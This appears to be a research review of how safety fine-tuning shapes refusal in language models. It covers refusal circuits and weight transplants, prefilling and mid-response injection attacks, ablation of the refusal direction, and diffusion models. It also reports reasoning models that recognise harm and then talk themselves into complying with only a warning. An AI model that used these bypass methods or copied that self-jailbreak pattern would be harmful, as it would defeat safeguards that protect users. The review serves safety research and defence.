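Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied refusal in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?* They built artificial requests by pairing a task with an object, since a task such as "design" is harmless with one object and dangerous with another. They then compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning, which trains a model away from unwanted outputs. All three made small changes to the MLP weights that acted mainly on unsafe requests, so that the activations for safe and unsafe requests formed separate groups. Jailbreaks worked when they produced activations similar to those of safe requests, because the model then processed them as safe. The researchers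 saw similar patterns in Llama models.

All three studies found that safety tuning changed the model's computation, but that the change was small compared with the abilities it left intact. Their evidence fits well with a model that could still write a harmful answer. It also means that looking inside a model won't necessarily reveal more thorough safety than the output probabilities do.

### How the training method shapes refusal

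If safety tuning only taught a model when to say "I cannot", we might expect different training methods to produce much the same mechanism. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem tested this in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026) by training three base models: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

They tuned each model in three ways: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning with written reasoning that explained why a request was safe or harmful, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then looked for each model's refusal circuit, the set of components that most affects whether it refuses. They swapped activations between runs on harmful and harmless requests, one component at a time, and measured the effect on refusal.

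The tuning methods produced different circuits. In all three models, each method shifted the refusal direction away from the base model's and produced a different new direction. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO produced the most similar directions. In Llama and Qwen, the separation between harmful and harmless requests peaked in the middle or later layers with those two methods, but grew gradually through the network after training with reasoning.

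The most influential components also differed. After supervised fine-tuning, the most influential part of Llama's circuit was an attention head that suppressed refusal. After training with reasoning, a single MLP near the end of the model had the largest effect, and after ORPO the effect was spread over several MLPs. The rate of harmful responses on one set of 420 prompts, including jailbreaks, fell from 65.5% for the base model to 34.3% after supervised fine-tuning, 6.7% after training with reasoning and 1.2% after ORPO.

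Nguyen and colleagues also compared two sets of layers. Activations separated harmful from harmless requests most strongly in the first set, which they associate with recognising harm. Swapping activations had the largest effect in the second, which they associate with executing the refusal. Strengthening the refusal direction in the recognition layers of the supervised Qwen model cut harmful responses by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 10.8 in the execution layers. In the Gemma model trained with reasoning, the reductions were 18.8 and 5.8 points. This supports the idea that a model first classifies the request internally and then prepares a refusal, although the two sets of layers overlapped in some of the tuned models.

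The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because both supervised methods used 20,000 prompts, while ORPO, which needs paired responses, used a different set of 11,179. Some of the differences may therefore come from the data. The models were also all of similar size, and the study did not test reinforcement learning in which a model trains on responses it generates during training.

### Moving refusal from one model to another

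A month earlier, in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) had looked for refusal in the model's weights. They copied selected weights from a safety-tuned model into a matching model without that tuning, and checked whether the resulting model refused. This tests whether those weights are enough to transfer refusal, which reading activations can't do.

Their largest test used RealSafe-R1-7B, a model trained on about 15,000 harmful requests and jailbreaks. They selected 100 harmful requests that it refused but its untuned counterpart answered. To test for false refusals, they also selected 100 harmless requests by a similar rule.

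| Weights copied from the tuned model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 8 | 2 |
| MLP, all layers | 61 | 33 |
| MLP, layers 8–11 only | 13 | 1 |
| Attention and MLP, first half of the model | 24 | 4 |
| Attention and MLP, second half of the model | 44 | 7 |

The MLP weights carried most of the refusal behaviour that Zong and colleagues could transfer, along with most of the false refusals. This suggests that the training didn't separate the ability to recognise harm from a general tendency to refuse. In models of this design, MLPs contain several times as many weights as attention does, so copying them replaces much more of the tuned model. That may partly explain why the MLP weights had a larger effect than the attention weights.

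Of the four-layer blocks of MLP weights, layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals, but only 13. Six of the seven blocks together restored 64, and adding the remaining block reduced the total to 61. The parts of the mechanism evidently depend on one another, so it makes little sense to assign each layer a fixed share of the refusals.

A pair of Llama models gave weaker results. On three sets of 30 harmful requests, copying the MLP weights restored 21, 4 and 17 refusals, while copying the attention weights restored 5, 0 and 0. Copying any single block of MLP weights restored at most two refusals.

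Both experiments used only requests on which the two original models disagreed, so they exaggerate the contrast seen in ordinary use. RealSafe's untuned partner, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, had already been trained on the outputs of a larger reasoning model, so it was not strictly a base model. The transplant therefore isolates the later safety training better than it isolates all the differences between an assistant and a base model.

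The transplants show how deep into the stack of layers refusal depends on changed weights, but not how deep into a response the changes have an effect. The same weights process every token, so a change in the middle layers could alter only the opening, as the measurements of per-token KL divergence suggest, or it could act throughout the answer.

### Refusals before safety tuning

The case for an internal change is weaker if base models already had much of the mechanism for refusing before safety tuning. Many base models do refuse harmful requests. In informal experiments published in September 2024, three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, compared with 90% for their chat versions.

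Nguyen and colleagues found that the base version of Qwen3-8B responded with stock refusal phrases to 17.2% of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The rate was 6.0% for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.4% for Gemma-2-9B.

Newer base models may have learned to refuse from chatbot responses accidentally included in their training text, as well as from the apologies in ordinary writing. Some developers also deliberately include instructions and responses in pretraining. The original LLaMA, one of the models in the 2024 experiments, was trained on text that predated ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were often short and blunt or consisted of claims not to understand, without the long moralising explanations of its chat version.

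The same experiments tested whether base and chat models refuse through the same internal mechanism. For small versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2, a refusal direction taken from the chat model could cause or prevent refusals in the base model. Tuning seemed to have strengthened a mechanism the base models already had. For the original LLaMA, removing the direction did not stop the base model's refusals, so tuning may have changed more in that model.

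Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, reached a different conclusion about OLMo-3-7B, whose developer has released copies from many stages of training. The refusal direction in the base model had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with the one in the final model. Random directions with a comparable spread would rarely exceed 0.070, so the base model had a weak precursor but nothing close to the finished mechanism. The similarity also stayed between 0.139 and 0.155 across 13 late copies of the base model, so pretraining was not gradually moving towards the later refusal direction.

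Reblitz-Richardson also tracked a small set of directions that separate moral from neutral text. These had almost stopped changing by the end of pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later training barely changed them. At every stage, a simple classifier could detect moral content from the activations with 100% accuracy. In OLMo-3, therefore, safety tuning built a mostly new refusal mechanism alongside an older representation of right and wrong.

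OLMo-3's refusals were only loosely connected to its moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that about three-quarters of what drove the refusals lay outside those directions, and the rest was little more than a single signal for harm. Llama-3.1-8B's refusals drew on moral content more broadly, so the pattern in OLMo-3 does not hold for every model.

Developers can also make a model safer before tuning begins. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety to the pretraining text. The resulting base models gave harmful responses to between 1.01% and 2.92% of a set of jailbreak prompts, depending on the version, compared with 9.89% for an ordinary base model. When a developer does this, comparing the base and tuned models will miss part of what makes the tuned model safe.

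### A real change can still be a small one

A refusal mechanism inside the model need not be hard to remove. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3, refusals on the test set fell from 25% to zero. The model's score on moral judgements fell only from 0.75 to 0.73, so it could still tell right from wrong about as well as before, but this no longer led it to refuse.

Other findings also suggest that refusal depends on a small part of the network. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Chen and colleagues (2025) in which about 5% of a model's neurons accounted for over 90% of the causal effect on safety. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes reducing this dependence by training several mechanisms that can replace one another. Each round of training disables the refusal directions found so far and trains the model to refuse without them.

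Researchers may also mistake a model's preparation of its opening words for a more general decision. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examined a signal in Qwen3-1.7B that predicted when the model would decline a factual question because it lacked the answer. When converted into tokens, the signal pointed most strongly to ten variants of "as", and nearly all of these refusals began "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". So the signal that had seemed to represent the model's ignorance mostly represented the first word of its reply, a few steps before the model produced it.

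This result doesn't transfer directly to safety. The paper found that the simple difference of averages, the method used to find the safety refusal direction, gave a different direction in this model, one that carried more information about the question's topic. But the result does show why predicting a refusal from activations is weak evidence for a deeper process. The experiments that separated harmfulness from refusal are stronger evidence, because they found a signal that tracked the harmfulness of the request even when the model's response didn't match it.

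If a model decides whether to refuse before its first word, that decision should also hold for the rest of the response. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) tested this in a model after harmful fine-tuning, grouping 110 harmful requests by the probability that the model would start with a refusal. That probability was at least 0.9 for 32 requests, but for 22 of them the model began by refusing and then produced harmful content.

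This model had been trained on harmful answers, so ordinary safety-tuned models may behave differently. Its internal state before the first word still strongly favoured a refusal, but in most cases the body of the response was unsafe anyway. The paper's proposed defence therefore trains the model to write complete refusals as well as to begin them.

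## The case that refusal persists because text continues as it began

Base models mostly keep refusing once someone has written "I cannot" for them, and safety-tuned models often finish a harmful answer once someone has started it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, published in June 2026, attributes both results to the tendency of models that write token by token to continue text as it began, which safety tuning did not create. On this view, the opening matters only because a response usually takes its direction there, so harmful text that appears later should be able to change that direction just as easily.

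### Autoregressive consistency

The paper calls this habit autoregressive consistency. A base model has this property on a collection of texts if, for any small margin ε, every text has a position after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. If ε is 0.02, for example, then from some point in each text onward, the model must give every token a probability above 0.98.

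Computer code can come close to this, because the syntax and the earlier lines leave few choices. The paper assumes that the property also holds for the responses in safety training data, both refusals and harmful answers. The definition is useful only if the position comes early, since any finite text satisfies it trivially once no tokens are left.

### Why later tokens would teach a model little

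Suppose a developer trains a base model to respond to a harmful request with "I cannot fulfill your request". Without this training, the model would probably start to answer, so it gives "I cannot" a low probability and the error on those words is large. Once "I cannot" is in place, the model already gives a high probability to something like "fulfill your request". The errors on those later tokens are small, so most of the change to the weights comes from the opening.

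The size of each correction follows from the training objective. A language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. At each position, training tries to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability of the correct token, meaning the one in the training response. If *z* is that token's logit, the gradient of the loss is

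∂(−ln *p*)/∂*z* = *p* − 1.

The gradient is negative because raising the correct token's score lowers the loss, and its size determines how strongly training raises that score. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.05, the gradient is −0.95. At a probability of 0.98, it is −0.02, so training raises the score nearly 50 times less strongly.

Near-certainty also keeps later tokens stable when training corrects the opening. All positions share the same weights, so these corrections could change later tokens too. But when a token's probability is already close to 1, a small change in its score hardly alters that probability.

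The paper uses these two facts to prove that supervised fine-tuning and DPO leave the later positions close to the base model. After one update, the later tokens are still almost as predictable as before, so the same argument applies to the next update with a slightly weaker guarantee. The proof adds up these small reductions in the guarantee over all of training.

The same reasoning applies to the rejected responses in DPO, which in safety training are usually harmful answers. If the base model assigns the later tokens in a harmful answer a probability close to 1, training barely lowers that probability, and a model that is already partway through such an answer will probably finish it.

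### Later tokens are far from certain

To check the assumption, the paper measured next-token probabilities in the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It used 256 harmful instructions, each paired with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of response, the probability of the actual next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off at around 0.5, far below the near-certainty in the theorem.

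| Probability of the correct token | Gradient on its score | Change in probability per unit of score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −0.95 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | −0.02 | 0.02 |

The gradient is *p* − 1, so it is more than half as large at a probability of 0.5 as at 0.05. An average probability of 0.5 means an average gradient of −0.5, however much the individual tokens vary. A refusal also has many more later tokens than opening ones. Five opening tokens at −0.95 add up to 4.75 in size, and 50 later tokens at −0.5 add up to 25. The effects on the weights don't add up the same way, since different tokens can pull the weights in different directions, but the later tokens still leave plenty for training to correct.

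The protection from side effects is also in doubt. The last column of the table is *p*(1 − *p*), the rate at which a token's probability changes with a small change in its own score. This rate is highest when *p* is 0.5. But an average probability of 0.5 could also come from a mixture of near-certain and very unlikely tokens, whose probabilities would change much less. The published averages don't distinguish between these cases.

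The theorem also applies only while the amount of training, measured as the number of updates times the size of each, stays below a cap. The cap is lower when the model is less certain of the later tokens. If later probabilities may move by at most 0.01, the cap is about 4.5 times as high when those tokens start at a probability of 0.98 as when they start at 0.5.

The paper acknowledges the gap and calls its measurements evidence for a "soft" analogue of the assumption. It points out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where several words could come next without changing the meaning. For example, after "I cannot", a refusal might continue with "fulfill", "help" or "assist".

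This reply is somewhat persuasive. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to "fulfill", 0.45 in total to other words that continue the refusal, and 0.05 to words that lead towards an answer. Training could still change the wording of the refusal a lot, but it has little left to change about whether the model refuses. Later tokens could therefore have large gradients while safety barely changes. However, the theorem doesn't make this argument rigorous, because it concerns the probability of an exact word rather than the probability that the response continues as it began.

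Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, gives a proof closer to what the argument needs. According to the proof, gradient-based alignment concentrates on the positions where a response's harmfulness is decided and has no effect beyond them. If every likely continuation is equally harmful, even when the exact words are uncertain, the choice of the next word doesn't change the harm, so training that favours less harmful responses provides no signal there. Because the signal depends on where harmfulness is decided, a response that turned harmful only in its last step should still receive a training signal at that step.

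### Other explanations for early learning

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, by Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (AAAI 2026), gives different reasons for the same pattern. It is the published version of the work that counted the tokens a base model favours more than its tuned version does.

Bach and colleagues argue that the training signal weakens with position in any model that writes token by token. Early tokens depend on less text, so the signal reaches the relevant weights more directly. They are also context for every later prediction, so errors at many later positions help shape how the model processes the early tokens, whereas the last token of a response affects only its own prediction.

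If predictability weakens the signal, a late token to which the model assigned a low probability should still produce a strong correction, whereas if position weakens it, the correction should be weak for any late token. The available evidence favours predictability, because models can learn to return to a refusal partway through a response when their training includes examples of it.

Bach and colleagues define a measure of gradient size at each position, which could test their account directly, but they report no results for it. They rely largely on the count of tokens that the base model favours. This count is an odd sign of incomplete learning because it is highest in the opening, where tuning has changed the model most. They also compared the base version of Llama 3.1 with the tuned version of Llama 3, so some of the differences may come from the change of version.

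In a more informative experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they intervened during generation to lower the scores of tokens that its base model favoured, in proportion to the difference between the two models. This cut the success rate of a four-token prefilling attack from 47.5% to 0.2%, and most general benchmark scores changed by no more than about two percentage points.

If tuning had not changed the model's predictions after those four tokens, there would have been no difference from the base model to amplify. The tuned model must therefore still have had some tendency to refuse, though it was too weak to produce a refusal without amplification. The experiment doesn't show how far into a response that tendency lasts, because four tokens is still very early.

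The training data may also be partly responsible. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues truncated the responses in preference datasets at various points and trained reward models and DPO models on what remained. They found that the signal distinguishing preferred from rejected responses is often concentrated in the early tokens. A model trained on such data would have more to learn from the opening even if gradients were equally strong at every position.

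### Harmful text partway through a refusal

If a model continues in whatever direction its text is already going, harmful text inserted well into a refusal should redirect it. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* reports that harmful text inserted at random points in a refusal redirected both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma 2 9B more than 75% of the time.

The paper then compared three kinds of further training for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The ranges in the table show the attack success rate as the harmful text grew from 25 to 100 tokens.

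| Further training | Harmful text partway through a refusal | Harmful text at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 76.6–85.8% | 75.3–84.3% |
| Returning to a refusal after a harmful opening | 18.4–34.3% | 3.8–20.9% |
| Returning to a refusal after harmful text within it | 2.7–5.9% | 6.5–21.2% |

The top row is the best evidence for the view. After training on ordinary refusals, the model was about as easy to redirect partway through a refusal as at the start, with small differences that fall within the variation between runs, so a refusal already on the page gave almost no protection. If the opening had a special influence on the rest of the response, an intact refusal there should have made the model harder to redirect.

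Training the model to recover from harmful openings helped much less when the harmful text came later. The paper's own method, called adversarial safety alignment, is meant to cover the whole response. For each harmful request, it searches a range of points within a refusal for the one where the model is most likely to continue with harmful text, then trains the model to refuse from there. Half of the training examples are ordinary harmless requests, included to keep the model useful.

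The method also worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma 2 9B, where harmful text within a refusal succeeded at most 10.4% of the time. On Gemma, however, harmful openings succeeded 13.8% to 29.2% of the time with this method, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% with the training designed for them. Learning to recover at one point in a response doesn't fully carry over to another, which suggests that position still has some effect.

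The absolute rates are probably too high. In the paper, an attempt counted as successful if none of a list of refusal phrases appeared in the next 50 tokens, so rambling or harmless text would count as harmful. Qi, Panda and colleagues found a lower rate for harmful openings in Llama-2-7B-Chat when they used GPT-4 as the judge. The comparison between the start and the middle of a response is more reliable than either rate, because the same scoring rule applied to both.

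The result also shows a weakness in the theory. Once the harmful text appears, the response contains a long refusal and a short piece of an answer, and a tendency to continue the text could favour either one. In practice, the model usually continues the more recent text. This fits the paper's description of consistency as a local tendency, but the paper's definition gives no rule for choosing between the two, so it could not have predicted this outcome without the experiment.

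### Refusals that turn into answers by themselves

The redirected refusals changed course after someone else added text. A model that begins to refuse and then changes course without added text is harder for the theory to explain. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, from November 2026, reports this behavior in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model, after it was fine-tuned on 300 harmful programming examples.

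Of the study's 110 harmful requests, 68 had an initial refusal probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and 52 of these still ended in harmful content. So did nine of the ten requests between 0.3 and 0.6. Another 22 requests at 0.9 or above also ended in harmful content, for a total of 83 of the 110.

Autoregressive consistency predicts the opposite, since a response that opens with a refusal should go on refusing. One could defend the theory by arguing that the fine-tuning had changed the model. The training examples were complete harmful answers, which could have made such answers more likely at every position, even after an apology. But then the model's later behaviour depends on what it has learned about later positions, and a refusal persists only if training has not taught the model to abandon it. Other researchers have shown that harmful fine-tuning can also make commercial models refuse and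 then comply.

The same study tested whether models learn anything from the later words of a refusal. It fine-tuned five models on harmful data while adding different kinds of safety training. In every version shown here except the first, the safety training included a penalty that kept the model's first-token predictions close to those of the original model.

| Safety training during harmful fine-tuning | Average attack success rate |
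|---|---|
| None | 95.08% |
| First-token penalty only | 71.91% |
| Penalty, plus training on the first token of a refusal | 61.68% |
| Penalty, plus training on the whole refusal | 23.05% |

Training on the later tokens of a refusal reduced harmful responses by more than half, and in the coding model the average rate fell from 79.20% to 14.60%. This training would have added little if the rest of a refusal followed automatically from its first token. A language-model judge scored the text after the refusal, so an apology at the start could not make a harmful response look safe.

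One token is a very short opening, though. "I'm" can lead to an apology or an offer of help, and the theory doesn't imply that the first token determines the rest of the response. A fairer test would compare training on the first five tokens with training on all of them. The models were also learning from harmful answers throughout, which doesn't happen in ordinary safety tuning.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model can also switch from harmful text to refusal. When the researchers inserted the chat template's marker for the start of the assistant's turn into a response that had already become harmful, the model tended to refuse. The harmful text was still in the sequence, so if the model had simply been continuing it, the marker should have made no difference.

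The marker plausibly begins a new turn that need not continue the previous one, but this explanation still gives the start of a response a special status. The template has marked that position as the place where the model selects how to respond, and the marker has the same effect when it appears elsewhere. The paper also reports that the model's internal safety signals grow stronger as a harmful response gets longer. The model evidently keeps some capacity to refuse while it writes harmful text, though that capacity has little effect on its next word.

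### Models that need not write from left to right

Most language models write a response from its first token to its last, so it is hard to separate the effect of a token's position from the effect of the order in which it was written. Diffusion language models offer a way to separate them because they could, in principle, write the last sentence first. They start with a response made up entirely of blanks. At each step, the model predicts a token for every blank and keeps some of those predictions, until the response is complete.

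If refusals came first only because each token continues the ones before it, a diffusion model, which need not generate text from left to right, would have no obvious reason to put refusals first. In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined two tuned diffusion models, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and Dream-v0-Instruct-7B. The words "sorry" and "can't" were most often the top prediction in the first 2% to 8% of positions and the first 8% of steps.

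This is weaker evidence against the theory than it appears. Diffusion models also learn from text that people wrote, and people tend to refuse at the start. LLaDA can fill in a response in any order, but it worked almost steadily from left to right in a test by Xie, Song and Luo (2025). Their paper, *Where to Start Alignment?*, recorded which positions LLaDA filled at each step as it wrote 128-token responses in 32 steps. The pattern held for both harmful and harmless requests.

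Wang and colleagues separated writing order from position more directly. They fixed a short phrase at one of several places in a 128-token response before the model began to write, so only the phrase's position varied. The table shows the share of responses that Llama Guard 3 judged unsafe.

| Model | Phrase fixed in advance | No phrase | At the start | A quarter of the way in | Three-quarters of the way in |
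|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA base | Refusal | 86.3% | 7.7% | 35.1% | 41.9% |
| Dream base | Refusal | 66.5% | 10.9% | 35.8% | 60.4% |
| LLaDA tuned | Compliance | 1.3% | 93.9% | 51.1% | 29.7% |
| Dream tuned | Compliance | 1.9% | 74.1% | 20.5% | 5.1% |

The refusal phrase had its largest effect at the start in all four models, so position matters even when the order in which the text is fixed does not vary. But placing it three-quarters of the way into the response still halved the rate of unsafe responses from the LLaDA base model. Most of the response comes before that point, so the model must have been fitting earlier text to later text. Left-to-right continuation alone would not explain this, but a broader form of consistency would, in which a model makes each part of a response agree with whatever is already fixed.

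Xie and colleagues concluded instead that, in LLaDA, the middle of a response matters more for safety than the start. In their tests, the model often began to comply after a compliant phrase at the start, but soon returned to refusing. A compliant phrase in the middle was more likely to produce a harmful response, even when the model had opened with a refusal.

The disagreement probably comes from the choice of phrases. Xie and colleagues used general expressions of agreement at the start and phrases from the middle of a set of instructions later in the response, so their comparison changed both content and position. Wang and colleagues used the same phrase everywhere, which makes their results better evidence about position. Even so, LLaDA returned to refusing after a compliant start, which is a clear case of text not continuing as it began.

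Wang and colleagues also looked at what the tuned models predicted before fixing each token. In 98% of LLaDA's unsafe responses, a word associated with refusal was the top prediction for at least one of the first 16 positions at some stage. The model went on to fix such a word in only 4.1% of the unsafe responses, compared with 98% of the safe ones. The refusal signal lasted an average of 21.3 steps in safe responses and 7.4 in unsafe ones, and Dream showed a similar difference.

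Some of these signals may have been false alarms, since the list of refusal words for Dream included "information" and "important". But the difference in how long they lasted is large, and it arose while the relevant positions were still blank. Whether a refusal appeared in the finished text seems to have depended partly on how strongly the model favoured one before it had written any refusal text to continue from.

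## What models do at the end of a response

Safety-tuned models sometimes end a response with a caution as well as opening with one, so the effects of tuning could also be concentrated in the last lines. There is much less evidence for this than for concentration at the start. Researchers have compared tuned and base models token by token over the first part of a response, but nobody seems to have published the same comparison for the last sentence. Most of what is known about closings comes from studies of other questions.

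Models also do several different things at the end of a response. A model may answer a harmful request in full and then add a warning, which leaves the answer unchanged. It may write harmful content and then refuse, which contradicts the content but doesn't remove it. Or it may stop, which it does by choosing an end token in the same way it chooses every word. Stopping adds no text, so the only way to tell whether tuning affected it is to check the model's probabilities.

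### Warnings attached to an answer

The best count of warnings comes from a study of reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before they answer. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a public safety test. Llama Guard classified each final response as harmful or not, and a second language model checked whether the trace identified the risk.

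Nearly 80% of the unsafe responses that Mao and colleagues analysed came from what they call self-jailbreak, where the model identified the danger early in its reasoning trace and then reasoned its way to answering anyway. For DeepSeek-R1, the share was 93.7%. Some other unsafe responses came from harm misidentification, where the model never identified the danger.

They then read the traces and responses and sorted the self-jailbreaks into three types. In the "warning" type, the model assumes that a warning or disclaimer is enough to deal with the harm. In "benign reframing", it reinterprets the request as innocent, for instance as a student's question. In "logical fallacies", it is confused by complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt and draws a wrong conclusion.

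| Model | Warning | Benign reframing | Logical fallacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0% | 40.9% | 2.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58.5% | 39.2% | 2.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9% | 36.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.2% | 38.6% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 36.9% | 4.2% |

The percentages are shares of self-jailbreaks. For DeepSeek-R1, they imply that roughly 53% of all unsafe responses were of the warning type. They don't show how often a model adds a warning when it answers an ordinary risky question, because they cover only responses that had already failed a safety test.

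The classification also did not record where the warning appeared in the response. Mao and colleagues describe the model as appending it, which suggests the end, but a response that opened with a disclaimer and then gave the harmful content would presumably be classified the same way. The study is therefore good evidence that models detect danger and respond with a warning, but weak evidence that the warning comes last.

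Bach and colleagues report a similar gap in a smaller count. They prefilled 384 responses from Qwen3-8B with harmful text. Of the 369 responses that ended up harmful, 136 explicitly discussed safety, as did nine of the 15 safe ones. The model could therefore raise safety after a harmful opening, but when it did, the response was usually still harmful. The discussion must have come after the prefilled text, but it could have been anywhere from the next sentence to the last.

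In a model that writes from left to right, a closing warning can't change the words before it. But the model may have written a milder answer before the warning because it was already treating the request as dangerous, and counting warnings can't rule that out.

### Refusals that wait for the end of a sentence

A late refusal is easier to locate than a warning because the response clearly changes direction. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2026) examined responses that began partway through a sentence. It tested tuned Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. Harmful content typically appeared before that sentence ended, and refusals mostly came after it.

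*Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Language Models* (Kim, Park and Choi, 2025), an earlier version of the work, gives rates for each model on 210 harmful questions. The table shows one of the paper's two test conditions. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Model | Harmful, no refusal | Harmful, then a refusal | Share of harmful responses with a late refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 70% | 3% | 4% |
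| Gemma-2-2B | 46% | 13% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41% | 26% | 39% |
| EXAONE-3.5-2.4B | 32% | 21% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 12% | 30% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 4% | 26% | 87% |

The two Llama models are the most useful comparison. The tuned version changed course after 39% of its harmful starts and the base version after 4%, so tuning seems to have had an effect beyond the first few tokens. But in the other test condition, late refusals made up 5% of the tuned model's responses and 7% of the base model's, so any effect tuning had there was not an increase in refusals after the sentence.

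Late refusals were also rare when the response began normally. The five tuned models produced harmful content followed by a refusal in at most 5% of these cases. They usually refused at once, so there was no harmful content to reverse.

These refusals come after harmful content, but they can still be near the start of the response, because the sentence before them may be only a dozen words long. The result is therefore better evidence about sentence boundaries than about how responses end. It suggests that a model that can't refuse at its first token may refuse at the next point where a new statement could begin.

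The most likely reason is that people write this way too. Someone who has second thoughts while giving instructions will usually finish the sentence before taking the instructions back, so a model trained on human text would assign a low probability to an apology in the middle of a clause. Kim and colleagues found some causal support for this. When they moderately strengthened neurons whose activity tracked sentence-ending punctuation, the models refused more often. When they strengthened the neurons further, the models produced unrelated text.

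Further refusal training alone did not remove the delay. In the 2025 experiments, Kim and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful requests, written as complete sentences and paired with refusals. The model then refused much more often, but in many cases it still finished the sentence first. Harmful responses with no refusal fell from 41% to 1%, while harmful responses followed by a refusal rose from 26% to 42%.

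A model can learn to break off mid-sentence to refuse, so its strong tendency to do so at sentence ends is not a fixed limit on what it can write. When the training examples put refusals mid-sentence, both rates fell to 1% or less. However, the 2026 study found that this kind of training carried over poorly to other cases and made harmful responses more common in Qwen3-4B.

### Stopping is also a choice

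A chat model finishes its response by generating an end token, which causes the software to stop running the model. At the end of each sentence, the model divides its probability between this token and the words that could start another sentence. A closing warning appears only if the model gives some probability to continuing when it could have stopped.

At the end of a response, tuning could therefore make a warning more likely if the model continues, or it could make the model less likely to stop. A result from Bach and colleagues seems to support the second possibility. In their count of tokens that the base model favours, an end token was the most common, with 117 occurrences against 72 for the next most common token.

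Base and chat models may differ in the probability they give an end token simply because they are trained to use different ones. Llama 3 models have one token for the end of a document and another for the end of a turn in a conversation. A base model is trained mostly on the first, and a chat model learns to use the second, so the two could give the same end token different probabilities even when they are equally likely to stop. Adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that end a response would show whether this explains the difference.

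A model can also appear safe because it stops early. In the 2026 study by Kim and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B ended its output almost immediately when given a complete harmful question. Its attack success rate was therefore 0%, although it had no safety tuning and hadn't refused anything.

*Derailing Non-Answers via Logit Suppression at Output Subspace Boundaries* (Dam, Knochelmann and colleagues, 2025) found that refusals in some reasoning models depend on tokens at the boundaries of the output.

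A commercial assistant's response may also end because another program stopped it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes refusals written by the model from blocks by the provider's classifiers, which can act before or during generation, and blocks by filters that act on the finished output. On 7,664 prompts, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote 790 refusals, while a classifier stopped the request 794 times. Output filters acted only three times on Gemini 3.1 Pro and once on Claude Haiku 4.5. Counting every missing or shortened answer as a refusal by the model would have roughly doubled Opus 5's total.

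### Whether training rewards a closing warning

The ratings used for preference training may be another cause. Suppose raters tend to prefer an answer that ends by advising the user to be careful over an otherwise identical answer. Preference training would then teach the model to add the advice but not to change the body, which was the same in both answers. This would explain why a model warns and complies in the same response, but it is conjecture. No published experiment seems to have compared ratings for pairs of answers that differ only in a closing warning.

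The closest evidence from preference data suggests the opposite. In *Shallow Preference Signals*, Qi, Qiu and colleagues trained reward models on responses with the closing and much of the body cut off, then tested how often the models picked the better response on a standard benchmark.

| Share of each response kept | Accuracy, Skywork data | Accuracy, RLHFlow data |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75.85% | 65.96% |
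| First 50% | 75.88% | 72.16% |
| First 40% | 76.35% | 69.71% |
| First 33% | not given here | 62.44% |
| First 25% | 69.92% | not given here |

Removing the second half of every response did not make the reward models less accurate, and with the RLHFlow data it made them more accurate. If closing warnings often decided which response people preferred, removing them should have lowered accuracy somewhat.

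That result makes it less likely that closings have a strong effect in general preference data, but they could still have one on risky requests. Most comparisons in such datasets depend on helpfulness or correctness, where a safety warning hardly matters. A cautious response may also be cautious from its first sentence, so a reward model could predict the rater's choice without the end of the response. Raters could therefore like closing warnings without this showing in the results from truncated data.

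Qi, Qiu and colleagues also had a DPO-trained model write only the first part of each response and let the model from before that training write the rest. They report a better trade-off between reward and divergence from the earlier model. The earlier model wrote the endings, so whatever DPO training changes in endings can't add much to the reward. However, the experiment concerned general preferences, and the earlier model may already have learned to add warnings.

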